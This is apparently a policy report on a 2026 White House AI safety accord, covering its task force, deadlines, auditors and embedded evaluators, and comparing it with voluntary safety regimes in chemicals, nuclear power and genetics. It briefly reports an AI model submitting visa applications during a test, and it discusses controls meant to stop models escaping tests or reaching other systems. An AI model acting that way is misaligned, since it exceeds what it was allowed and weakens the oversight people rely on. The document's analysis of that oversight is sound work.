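Trump said he would name someone to oversee the agreement, along with a committee of about ten people. In October he created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes the task force's job as putting the accord into practice. Clayton may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards.

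Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force had adopted its charter by 15 October. It started work with a 120-day deadline, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. If the 120 days began when the task force adopted its charter, they will end in mid-February 2027.

By then the task force had already taken its first "action". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that it did so because of an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. Stan writes that the task force told AI companies to report such incidents and warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

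About two weeks after the companies signed the accord, an official body asked them to report incidents to the government. Such reporting is not among the accord's four commitments, which concern the companies' own organization. The request also goes further than California's SB 53, which did not cover the Hugging Face attack.

The accord gives the task force no power to punish anyone. But after the suspension of Fable 5 in June, companies may doubt that a request from the director of national intelligence is optional. The accord is harder to classify as either law or company policy because the administration behind it has already found other ways to impose a penalty.

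### The dates announced in December

For its first nine weeks the accord had no deadlines. On 3 December the task force met representatives of the six companies, and they agreed on dates for its "four central goals", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The White House published the dates that evening.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the accord's deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review its compliance.

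Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that the year-end roadmaps should cover cybersecurity and biosecurity risks. The companies must also announce a process for controls that monitor how models behave in "critical areas", to prevent unintended access to other systems. Nobody has defined the critical areas, so one company could include every test of an agent while another includes only tests that involve hacking.

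The companies must hire their auditors by the end of the year, and the minimum standards are due in January. But the accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit, fixing the problems an auditor finds, or putting the safeguards fully into practice.

It is also unclear how firm the existing dates are. Stan lists only the board meeting as an aim, but Faisal reports that the White House described the measures in general as commitments the companies "will aim" to meet. Under that wording, a company that had no auditor on 1 January could say it had tried to hire one.

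The first deadlines seem to require little, since companies have only four weeks to choose an auditor, agree on the scope of its work and give it access to secret models. Companies that accepted the date probably either had an auditor in mind already or expect to sign a contract now and settle the details later.

Faisal reports that the task force and the companies will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum. This could avoid six parallel sets of talks, but the Forum's membership doesn't match the list of signatories. At the end of 2024, its members included Microsoft and Amazon, which have not signed the accord, but not Nvidia or xAI, which have. Unless the Forum has admitted Nvidia and xAI since then, they will depend on an organization run by their competitors to communicate with the task force.

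### The accord and the 2023 commitments compared

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord, with the December dates |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 at first, 16 in the end | 6 |
| Precision | Eight promises, some naming particular risks and documents, others only to "work toward" a goal | Four promises about who checks what, with "critical areas" undefined |
| Deadlines | None | None at signing; two dates set in December |
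| Verification | Outside experts attack models, but nobody checks whether a company keeps its promises | An outside auditor chosen by each company assesses its controls |
| Named overseer | None | A task force chaired by the director of national intelligence |
| Penalties | None | None |

The accord is more specific than the 2023 text about which body inside or outside a company does the checking, but vaguer about what that body must look for, so it is not clearly more precise overall.

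The accord also gives outsiders less evidence for judging compliance than the 2023 commitments did. Wang and colleagues could score 16 companies on those commitments because many of the promised actions produced public documents. Under the accord, an auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the four commitments requires publishing them, so a company could comply fully and leave almost no public record of it.

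The accord's deadlines are an advance, and its signatories' record on the Seoul deadline gives some idea of whether they will meet them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI met the Seoul deadline. xAI was six months late, so it is the company most likely to be late again.

The other large change is the overseer, Clayton's task force. It can at least ask each company on 1 January to name its auditor, though this check will be less useful if the answers stay private.

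Britain took a different approach the same month with the Dumfries House Principles, a pledge of general aims. Such aims may be easier for companies and governments with different views to accept, but they include no deadline like the accord's 31 December one, after which anyone can ask whether a company has hired an auditor.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two signatories let outside evaluators into their companies before the accord had any deadlines. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, the nonprofit that also tracks companies' safety frameworks, had received access similar to an employee's. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

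Both companies limit what the evaluators may publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and fewer rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although the company can redact confidential information and request delays.

Some limits are reasonable, since a careless report could reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. But a reader of a blacked-out passage cannot tell whether it contained a security detail or an embarrassing result. A delay could matter even more, because if an assessor publishes a serious weakness two months after a model's release, customers will have used the model all that time without knowing.

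Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks. The comparison is apt for access, but bank examiners work for a government regulator with legal powers over the bank. METR has only the access Anthropic agreed to give it. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish harsh findings, even if the company has no veto. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

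Because METR works inside two rival companies, it can compare their controls directly, which no company can do for itself, and its reputation doesn't depend on a single client. If both companies let it publish comparable findings, readers would learn more from the two reports together than from either alone.

These arrangements may already satisfy the third commitment, because the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", but that depends on their scope. An evaluator could test whether a model can help make a weapon without assessing whether the company's controls would stop the model from escaping a test. If the arrangements do count, Anthropic and OpenAI have little more to do by the 31 December deadline, and the other four companies' actions will better show whether the deadline changes anything.

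The accord's influence on the two announcements is uncertain. Both came after the signing, but agreements about access to secret models take time to negotiate, and both companies had worked with outside testers for years. The summer's incidents could have led to both the accord and the new evaluators.

### Objections and replies

Many critics object first to the lack of penalties. Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told NPR that reducing AI's risks would take strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should put "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the recent hacking incidents.

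Supporters think a voluntary pledge leaves useful room to experiment. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the same university, said the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including by finding better safety methods. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways, though it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Zuckerberg called it "a start" that the whole industry could accept.

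Both sides have a point, because some of the accord's commitments are much harder to keep than others. A company doesn't need the threat of a fine to form a team or hire an auditor, since these cost little compared with developing a model. The lack of a penalty will matter more if an auditor reports that the controls on an almost finished model do not work, because the company will then have to choose between delaying the model and releasing it with a known fault.

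Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An assessor might agree to examine only a narrow part of a company's work, or might have helped design the controls it is judging. In either case, customers could mistake a favorable report for a broad endorsement.

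Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose commercial ties before they start, explain their methods and limits, and submit to independent quality review. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit if companies had to hire firms like hers, but the problem she describes is still real. She accepts that neither technical evaluators nor traditional auditors are automatically qualified to assess a whole AI system, and that costly requirements could exclude smaller developers.

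If Clayton allows the industry to create a self-regulatory organization, that organization could write the missing rules for auditors, but the companies under review would then help decide how strict those rules are. Even strict rules could not supply evaluation methods that don't exist yet. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

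Critics can also object that each company picks its own assessor. A company could choose the one it expects to be most lenient, and an assessor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Companies also choose their own auditors in financial reporting, but the accord provides for private assessors without any equivalent of the independent accounting board that Gallagher presents as a model.

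A company may be able to give an assessor deep access only if it trusts the assessor with its secrets. That is a good reason to give the company some say in the choice, but the decision doesn't have to be entirely its own. A government could, for example, approve a list of qualified assessors and let each company choose from it.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait*, published in December 2026, calls for internal evaluation, assessment by qualified third parties and mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It argues that companies and countries are racing without rules. Microsoft has its own interest in this proposal, because the mandatory testing would apply to "frontier-defining" models, most of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google currently make. But its position shows that a company can decline to sign a voluntary pledge and still favor stricter rules.

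### What would count as keeping each promise

In the first week of December the deadlines had not yet passed, so the accord had no record of compliance to judge. For each promise, the table lists fairly convincing evidence that a company had kept it, and ways a company could meet the wording without doing much.

| Promise | Due | Good evidence that a company kept it | What would leave doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
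| Internal team to monitor safety | 31 December 2026 | The company names the team's head and describes its powers | A new name for an existing team |
| External auditor | 31 December 2026 | The company names the auditor, its scope and any commercial ties | A narrow contract, or an auditor that helped design the controls |
| Roadmap for controls | 31 December 2026 | A public list of controls, each with a date | General goals with no dates |
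| Minimum internal standards | 31 January 2027 | Written requirements, already in force, that the auditor can test | Terms such as "appropriate" with no measure |
| Board committee meeting | 31 January 2027, as an aim | The company confirms the date and the members, and that the committee reviewed compliance | A meeting that includes executives as members, or one that only schedules a review |
| Working controls and a finished audit | No date | The auditor confirms what it tested, what failed and what the company fixed | A statement from the company alone |

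A company could satisfy the wording by renaming an existing team. That would be fine if the team already did the work well, but the accord would have had no effect. Outsiders would need to know what each company's monitoring looked like before 29 September to tell whether the accord changed it. Companies could easily publish this along with their roadmaps.

The last row matters most and will take the longest to judge. An auditor could find nothing wrong because the controls are good, because its contract excluded the weak ones, or because nobody yet knows how to test them. A report that describes a failure, followed by a delayed release or a visible fix, would be much better evidence that the accord had changed what a company does.

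## Voluntary regimes in chemicals, nuclear power and genetics

Six AI companies promised under the White House accord to hire auditors, but those auditors have no track record yet. Other industries have run voluntary safety programs for decades. American chemical companies started one without outside checks or sanctions and added auditors later. Nuclear power companies have long inspected one another's plants, which a government regulator also oversees. In genetics, scientists paused some of their own experiments in 1974, although no law required it.

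### Responsible Care before it had auditors

Responsible Care is a set of safety and environmental codes for chemical companies. It began in Canada in 1985, a year after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American Chemistry Council, the main US trade association, says it made the program a condition of membership in 1988. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) dates the American program to October 1989, when the association's members ratified it.

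Chemical companies had a strong reason to act together, because an accident at one company hurt even the careful ones. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and in industry polls, most people did not distinguish one company from another.

The codes listed more than 100 management practices but let each company set its own targets. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox note that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that ignored the codes, but had never done so by the time of the study. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The Seoul commitments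 leave AI companies much the same freedom.

King and Lenox could test whether the program worked because federal law required factories to report their toxic emissions, whether or not their owners had joined. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and industry. AI companies face no similar reporting requirement, so Wang and colleagues had to score them on what the companies chose to publish.

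Companies that joined tended to pollute more than similar companies that did not. In a simple comparison, members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than nonmembers. In a stricter test, which compared each company or facility with itself over time, King and Lenox found no statistically significant difference. They concluded that membership had not helped, but were cautious about saying it had done harm.

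Over the same ten years, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Researchers found that nonmembers improved at least as fast as members, so a member's falling emissions did not show that Responsible Care worked.

Nonmembers started to improve faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox mention the possibility that Responsible Care contributed to this by drawing the attention of activists and customers to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with nonmembers would miss some of the program's benefit.

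#### A second test of the effect on pollution

Companies choose whether to join, which makes it difficult to compare members with non-members. If companies with the hardest pollution problems are keenest to join, their slow progress may reflect those problems and not the program. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias with instrumental variables. The method needs a factor that makes a plant's owner more likely to join but does not otherwise affect the plant's pollution.

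*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier manuscript of the study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local regulators press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow must pay for that work whether or not it joins Responsible Care, so joining becomes cheaper. When Dow joins, all its plants join. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to change a plant in Louisiana. If pollution at the Louisiana plant then differs from pollution at similar plants whose owners did not join, the program is the likely cause.

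The published study covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of average reductions.

Two studies with different methods found no sign that Responsible Care reduced pollution, but the size of the increase is less certain. The earlier manuscript, which used fewer plants, found smaller increases and only in some of its tests. The method would also give a misleading result if Dow responded to the pressure in New Jersey by moving dirty production to Louisiana, because pollution there would rise for a reason unrelated to the program.

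King and Lenox suggest how membership might even make a company worse. Outsiders who see that a company has signed a respected code may stop pressuring it, and after an accident the company can use its membership to argue that it was not negligent. A joint pledge on AI could have the same effect if lawmakers or customers treat signing as evidence of good conduct.

#### Fewer accidents

The same program seems to have worked much better against accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3 percent. A second method gave only 0.66, but even on that estimate, members avoided losses of about $180 million a year.

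A plausible reason for the difference is who suffers the harm. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and may kill its own workers, so the company gains by learning from other members how to prevent one. Routine emissions mostly harm neighbors, and the company pays to cut them. If so, a program without penalties can help companies do what already serves them. AI companies have a similar incentive to protect their model weights from theft, since they would lose a valuable asset. They have less to gain from preventing harm that would fall mainly on other people.

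### What outside auditors changed

Critics of the early program had asked for independent checks, and King and Lenox hoped such checks would let the industry identify and punish dirty companies. The association made certification by outside auditors mandatory from 2005.

Two later studies compared members with nonmembers before and after the change. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant change in the frequency or severity of accidents. Neither result rules out a small improvement. The auditors may also have had less to improve if the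 program had already prevented many accidents before 2005.

The result may partly reflect what the auditors check. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Management System Technical Specification*, they assess whether a company's management system meets a standard for how it plans, acts, checks the results and corrects mistakes. A company can have an orderly system for pursuing an easy target. Auditors under the White House accord are supposed to test the actual controls, but a company could still set itself an easy standard.

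The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, reports better results in *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025). It says members have cut greenhouse gas emissions relative to output by 14 percent since 2017, and sulfur oxides by 39 percent. It also says members have far fewer worker safety incidents than the chemical industry as a whole. These figures may be accurate, but they don't show what the same companies would have done outside the program, which the academic studies tried to estimate.

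In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later argued that effective programs combine impartial checks with pressure from outside the industry, such as the threat of regulation or a campaign by activists. Responsible Care gained impartial checks in 2005, but the auditors could not fine a company or close a plant. The nuclear industry's program had both impartial checks and outside pressure.

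### How nuclear companies inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board was mostly their own chief executives. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the first detailed account of what followed, Rees considers INPO a surprising success for self-regulation. Before the accident each company had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards they understood that one badly run plant could ruin them all, hence the book's title.

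The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling gave the fullest short description of INPO's methods, drawing partly on Rees, when it considered whether oil companies should copy them. Around 2010, when 26 companies ran 66 nuclear sites, the system worked as follows.

1. Inspection. Every two years about 20 people examined each site. Some were INPO's own staff, and the rest came on loan from other power companies, but never from the one under inspection. They spent two weeks at the plant and several more on preparation and review. They watched operators at work and in simulators, and did not follow a checklist.
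2. Private rating. INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Only site managers and chief executives saw the grades. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4.
3. Pressure among chief executives. Once a year INPO's president gathered all 26 chief executives in a private room and revealed every site's grade. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain why on the spot. Other companies often offered to lend experts. At the dinner, INPO publicly congratulated only the companies with a 1.
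4. Insurance. The industry's mutual insurer could look at the grades and charged less for well-rated sites. It also required companies to belong to INPO or show that they had equally good oversight. None had ever left.
5. The regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran its own inspections and could fine a company or close its plant. INPO met the NRC four times a year and notified it of serious problems at particular plants.

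The steps support each other. A company may speak frankly to inspectors because they do not publish what they find, and the inspectors know enough about reactors to notice what a government official might miss. The annual meeting makes it hard for an executive to ignore a bad grade, which also raises the company's insurance premium. If all this fails, INPO can turn to an authority that can close the plant.

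INPO also spends heavily on its inspectors. It had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million in 2010, close to $1 million for each American reactor, and it matched industry salaries. Its authority took time to establish. According to slides published by CSIS, a think tank, some members challenged INPO during the first five years, and a review by senior executives then gave it more power.

#### Peach Bottom

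The best-known test of the system came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the NRC to shut the plant in 1987, and describes the case as the moment the industry learned how much power INPO had. The NRC has a larger role in records from the time than in the commission's account.

In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the utility's board a long letter about the company's failures. Austin (1988), a company executive, forwarded it to the NRC. Most of the dates below come from that letter, and the last two come from the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert and a later NRC assessment.

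| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds that performance is declining and tells the utility's top executives |
| December 1985 | INPO's inspection leads to the lowest grade, 5 |
| October 1986 | Some areas have improved, and the grade rises to 4 |
| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut down after reports that operators slept on duty |
| September 1987 | INPO inspects again and returns the plant to a 5 |
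| January 1988 | Pate blames the company's senior management and asks it to show his letter to the NRC, the insurer and the plant's co-owners |
| February 1988 | The utility's president resigns |
| April 1988 | The utility submits a comprehensive recovery plan |

The plant ran for about 15 months after the inspection that earned it a 5, INPO's lowest grade. During that time Pate wrote to the chief executive, met him privately and sent another team to check progress, but the company's leaders stayed defensive. The oil spill commission says that a 5 triggers a shutdown, but this grade did not trigger one.

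Engineers from General Electric, whom the utility had hired to make its operators more professional, first told its management what they had seen on shift. When that failed, they went to the NRC. The NRC issued its order after its investigators had validated the information they received, according to Stello (1988) in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*. Staff interviewed later described video games in the control room and one occasion when everybody there was asleep.

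The NRC had not been much quicker than INPO. It had criticized the plant's management in June 1986, and its chairman had met the chief executive that November, but neither step had much effect. The utility changed only after it lost the right to run its reactors.

INPO had far more influence once the plant was closed. The utility needed the NRC's approval to restart it, and a panel of industry executives assembled by INPO criticized the utility's recovery plan. Pate told the board that the company had punished the operators but held nobody at headquarters accountable for the failure. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs. In its own assessment, the NRC credited "considerable prodding" by itself and other outside organizations for the utility's full response.

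The NRC also fined the utility $1.25 million, its largest fine up to then, and both reactors were still idle in January 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). Nearly two years without their output must have cost far more than the fine. The suspension of Fable 5 probably also cost Anthropic far more than a fine under SB 53 would have.

#### How strong the evidence for INPO is

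American nuclear plants became safer after INPO began its work. They had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, for example, and the oil spill commission gives INPO some of the credit. But nobody can compare members with nonmembers, as researchers did for Responsible Care, because every company joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem is common in concentrated industries. Plants may also have improved because of the NRC, since the inquiry into Three Mile Island had called for stricter government standards, or because of what companies learned from the accident itself.

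INPO has also drawn criticism from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, which has accused it of inspecting some plants with too little rigor and asked whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it. INPO has nevertheless lasted, and in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), it still describes itself as a self-regulator with a board of utility chief executives.

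The electric power industry's handling of coal ash is a rough comparison. Political opposition blocked regulation of this toxic waste from coal plants, and utilities relied on a voluntary plan instead. In 2008 a dam holding coal ash gave way in Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons. A regulator might not have prevented the spill, but utilities did not reproduce the nuclear system for every hazard they managed.

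#### Whether AI companies could copy it

A disaster at one AI company could lead to restrictions on all of them, and the same threat brought the nuclear utilities together. AI companies are also few, and rich enough to pay for an institute like INPO. Embedded evaluators such as METR's team at Anthropic already resemble INPO's inspectors, although that team has only six people.

The largest difference between nuclear power and frontier AI is competition. King and Lenox observe that government regulation had reduced economic competition among nuclear utilities. A utility that lent its best engineer to a struggling plant in another state lost few customers by doing so. OpenAI would find it much harder to send engineers to inspect Google's unreleased models, and Google would have good reason to refuse them.

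The oil spill commission saw similar obstacles in offshore drilling. Nuclear inspectors visit a limited number of fixed sites with a few known designs, while drilling companies keep moving to new places and new technology. Oil executives also worried about exposing trade secrets and breaking antitrust law. The commission still recommended an industry safety institute, but one independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby. Industry officials had told it that the lobby's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost every company could already do. A self-regulatory organization for AI would face the same danger if the companies put their lobbyists in charge.

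AI also lacks a regulator quite like the NRC, which licenses every reactor and keeps inspectors at the plants. European and American authorities have some power to take a model off the market. That power could give weight to an industry inspector's warning, but only if the inspector were allowed to report it to the authorities. The White House accord gives auditors no stated duty to report such warnings.

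### The pause on recombinant DNA experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes for cancer or drug resistance might escape the laboratory. In April 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford led a National Academy of Sciences committee of researchers in the field. According to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*, the committee called for a temporary halt to the most dangerous experiments, an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a conference to decide what to do next.

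The journal *Science* published their appeal on 26 July 1974. Many scientists protested, but the pause "was universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. They agreed, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict guidelines. The NIH issued such guidelines in 1976, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia.

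Of the three cases, genetics best supports the view that an agreement can hold without a law. Scientists gave up experiments that they wanted to do, and rivals did not rush to do them first. Several conditions made this restraint easier.

The pause lasted about seven months, and the conference gave researchers a set time to reconsider it. The pause covered only some experiments, so a laboratory could carry on with other work. A scientist who waited therefore lost little, and a rival who cheated could gain only a short lead.

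Few laboratories could yet do the experiments, because the methods were so new. Many of the leading researchers knew each other, and some had signed the appeal. Each could therefore realistically expect the others to wait. Scientists could have cheated in secret, since nobody inspected the laboratories, but to get credit for their results they would have had to publish them, revealing the breach to the colleagues whose respect they wanted.

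Researchers were also unsure how dangerous the experiments were. They had little data to show that the work was safe, and laboratory workers would have been among the first exposed to a harmful organism. Even those who thought the risk was small could accept a short delay to find out more.

Money mattered most after the seven-month voluntary pause in genetics research. The NIH, which paid for much of American biomedical research, made its guidelines a condition of its grants, so a university that ignored them could lose its funding. This condition came too late to explain why scientists stopped work in 1974, but it better explains why restrictions continued after the pause. Scientists did know in 1974 that the NIH could impose such a rule, and Berg's committee had asked it to get involved.

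#### How far the comparison with AI goes

The pause resembles the halt that AI companies promised at Seoul, but halting would cost an AI company much more than it cost the biologists. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes biologists already weighing safety against commercial hopes, but in 1974 hardly anyone had a product to sell. A leading AI company that stopped for seven months would keep paying for staff and data centers while its customers moved to competitors' newer models.

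Cheating would also be harder to detect than it was among the biologists, because an AI company can benefit from a forbidden model without publishing anything, by using it internally to write code or speed up research. A pause among AI companies would therefore need some kind of inspection, which the biologists did without.

AI developers also disagree more about what they are trying to prevent. Berg's committee could name particular experiments and ask colleagues not to do them, while AI companies each set their own thresholds. A short pause before a scheduled conference might still be possible if it covered one well-defined activity, such as training a model above an agreed size, and if all the leading developers took part.

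The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money, and businesses such as Genentech, founded in 1976, were soon using the new methods. AI companies mostly fund their research privately, so no grant-making body has the influence over them that the NIH had over the researchers it funded. Governments have some influence as customers, but the Pentagon used its influence to press Anthropic to drop restrictions.

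## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The biologists of 1974 stopped their experiments without a law requiring it, while the owner of Peach Bottom changed its conduct only after a regulator closed the plant. The table compares both cases with the AI pledges and laws, and with two restrictions that AI companies adopted individually. The numbers in the last column refer to the five tests: done on time (1), done when costly (2), wording kept (3), breach answered (4) and conduct changed (5).

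| Case | Coordination | Precision | Verification | Penalty | Cost of keeping it | Threat of regulation | Outcome on the five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Same text for all | Mixed | Outsiders, from public documents | None | Low | High until 2025 | 1 partly, 2 unclear, 3 yes, 4 no, 5 unclear |
| Bletchley testing promise, 2023 | Shared statement | Low | Little | None | Low to medium | Some | 1 mostly no, 2 no, 3 yes, 4 no, 5 little |
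| Testing agreements, since 2024 | None: one company, one agency | Medium | The agency sees the model | None written | Low until 2026 | Varied | 1 mostly yes, 2 partly, 3 yes, 4 untested, 5 probably |
| Seoul duty to publish, 2024 | Same duty, own content | High on the date | Easy | None | Low | High in the EU, low in the US | 1 half, 2 untested, 3 yes, 4 no, 5 partly |
| Seoul promise to halt, 2024 | Same promise, own thresholds | Low | None | None | Very high | As above, then rising in California | 1 untested, 2 untested, 3 no, 4 no, 5 unclear |
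| EU AI Act and code, 2025 | Same duties for all | Medium | Regulator can demand documents | Up to 3% of turnover | Medium | Law in force | 1 unclear, 2 untested, 3 yes, 4 untested, 5 partly |
| California's SB 53, 2026 | Same duty, own content | Low on content | Weak before release | Up to $1 million per violation | Low | Law in force | 1 mostly yes, 2 disputed, 3 partly, 4 no action known, 5 partly |
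| White House accord, 2026 | Same duties, own auditors | Medium | Auditor the company picks | None written | Low so far | Rising | Too early for all five |
| Bans on military use | None | Medium | Text only | None | High | None | 1 at first, 2 no, 3 no, 4 no, 5 unclear |
| Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons | None | Medium | Little | A penalty for keeping them | High | None | 1 yes, 2 yes, 3 yes, 4 untested, 5 yes |
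| Responsible Care | Same codes, own targets | Low | Auditors from 2005 | Expulsion, unused | Low for accidents, high for pollution | Some | 1 unclear, 2 no, 3 yes, 4 no, 5 on accidents only |
| Nuclear inspections (INPO) | Whole industry | Medium | Strong | Insurance costs, and a regulator that can close plants | High | Regulator already there | 1 mostly yes, 2 after a closure, 3 yes, 4 yes, 5 probably |
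| Pause on DNA experiments, 1974 | Whole field, named experiments | High | Publishing would expose a cheat | None | Low to medium | Some | 1 yes, 2 yes, at modest cost, 3 yes, 4 untested, 5 yes |

Several entries are judgment calls. A whistleblower described a rushed safety check of GPT-4o, but the White House commitments set no minimum for testing, so their entry on the second test is "unclear". The halt promise fails the third test because companies changed their own frameworks, even though the Seoul text has not changed since 2024. SB 53 gets "partly" on that test for a similar reason. California has not weakened the law, but Anthropic put its legal duties in a document that commits it to less than its voluntary policy does.

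The testing agreements have no penalty of their own. When the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5, it used export law, which it could have done even if Anthropic had never signed one.

Anthropic's limits on military use were costly because they lost the company Pentagon business and led to its designation as a supply-chain risk. But the company could bear the loss. In November 2026 it went public in a record-breaking Nasdaq debut, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

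The entries in the "threat of regulation" column are the least certain, because they depend on what executives expected, and few of them wrote that down. The entry of "some" for Responsible Care is based only on the chemical industry's falling reputation in the 1980s, which made stricter laws plausible.

### Missing penalties

If voluntary promises fail for lack of penalties, we would expect burdensome ones to lapse until an authority can punish a breach. Peach Bottom fits this pattern best, because bad grades from INPO changed little until the regulator closed the plant. The suspension of Fable 5 looks similar, since Anthropic widened its promises to the government on the day the controls ended.

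In both cases the authority took away a product, which hurt far more than any fine in the table. SB 53 is therefore a weak test of this explanation, because its penalty is too small to change the choice it is supposed to affect.

The 1974 pause fits the pattern worst, since scientists kept it with no penalty in force. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons also fit poorly, because the company kept them despite being penalized for it. Leaders who care enough about a restriction may accept a large loss to keep it, so a penalty is not always necessary to make them keep it or enough to make them drop it.

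Two weeks before the White House accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards and mandatory audits. They said that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". This describes the halt promise well but the testing agreements less well, because in 2025 companies gave government testers more access than before without being forced to.

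### Rules that each company writes for itself

A different explanation is that coordination has never really been tried, because the companies agreed to have rules without agreeing on what the rules were. Gallagher argues that Anthropic's pause policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. Formally, Anthropic was not alone, since 20 companies promised at Seoul to halt in the extreme case, but each set its own threshold, so no company could know when another would stop. Of the cases, this explanation fits the halt promise best. The biologists, by contrast, named the experiments that everybody would give up.

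The Seoul duty to publish fits the coordination explanation worst. All 20 companies had the same duty, yet eight had published no framework for severe risks by December 2025. One fair reply is that companies weren't competing over publication, so a company that published had no reason to care whether its rivals did. But that leaves the explanation untested, because no group of AI companies has ever agreed on one threshold at which all of them would stop.

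### Checking without punishing

The testing agreements are the best case that supporters of verification could cite. The British institute could not block a release, but OpenAI still fixed some of the weaknesses the institute reported, though the fixes did not require giving up a launch.

The duty to publish is again the worst fit. METR's list showed which companies had no published framework, but no more frameworks were published in the ten months that followed. xAI measured its own model's dishonesty, published a figure well above its limit and released the model. The chemical industry's case is the closest to an experiment, because the trade association added outside auditors in 2005 and left most of the program unchanged. Researchers found no clear improvement in emissions or accidents.

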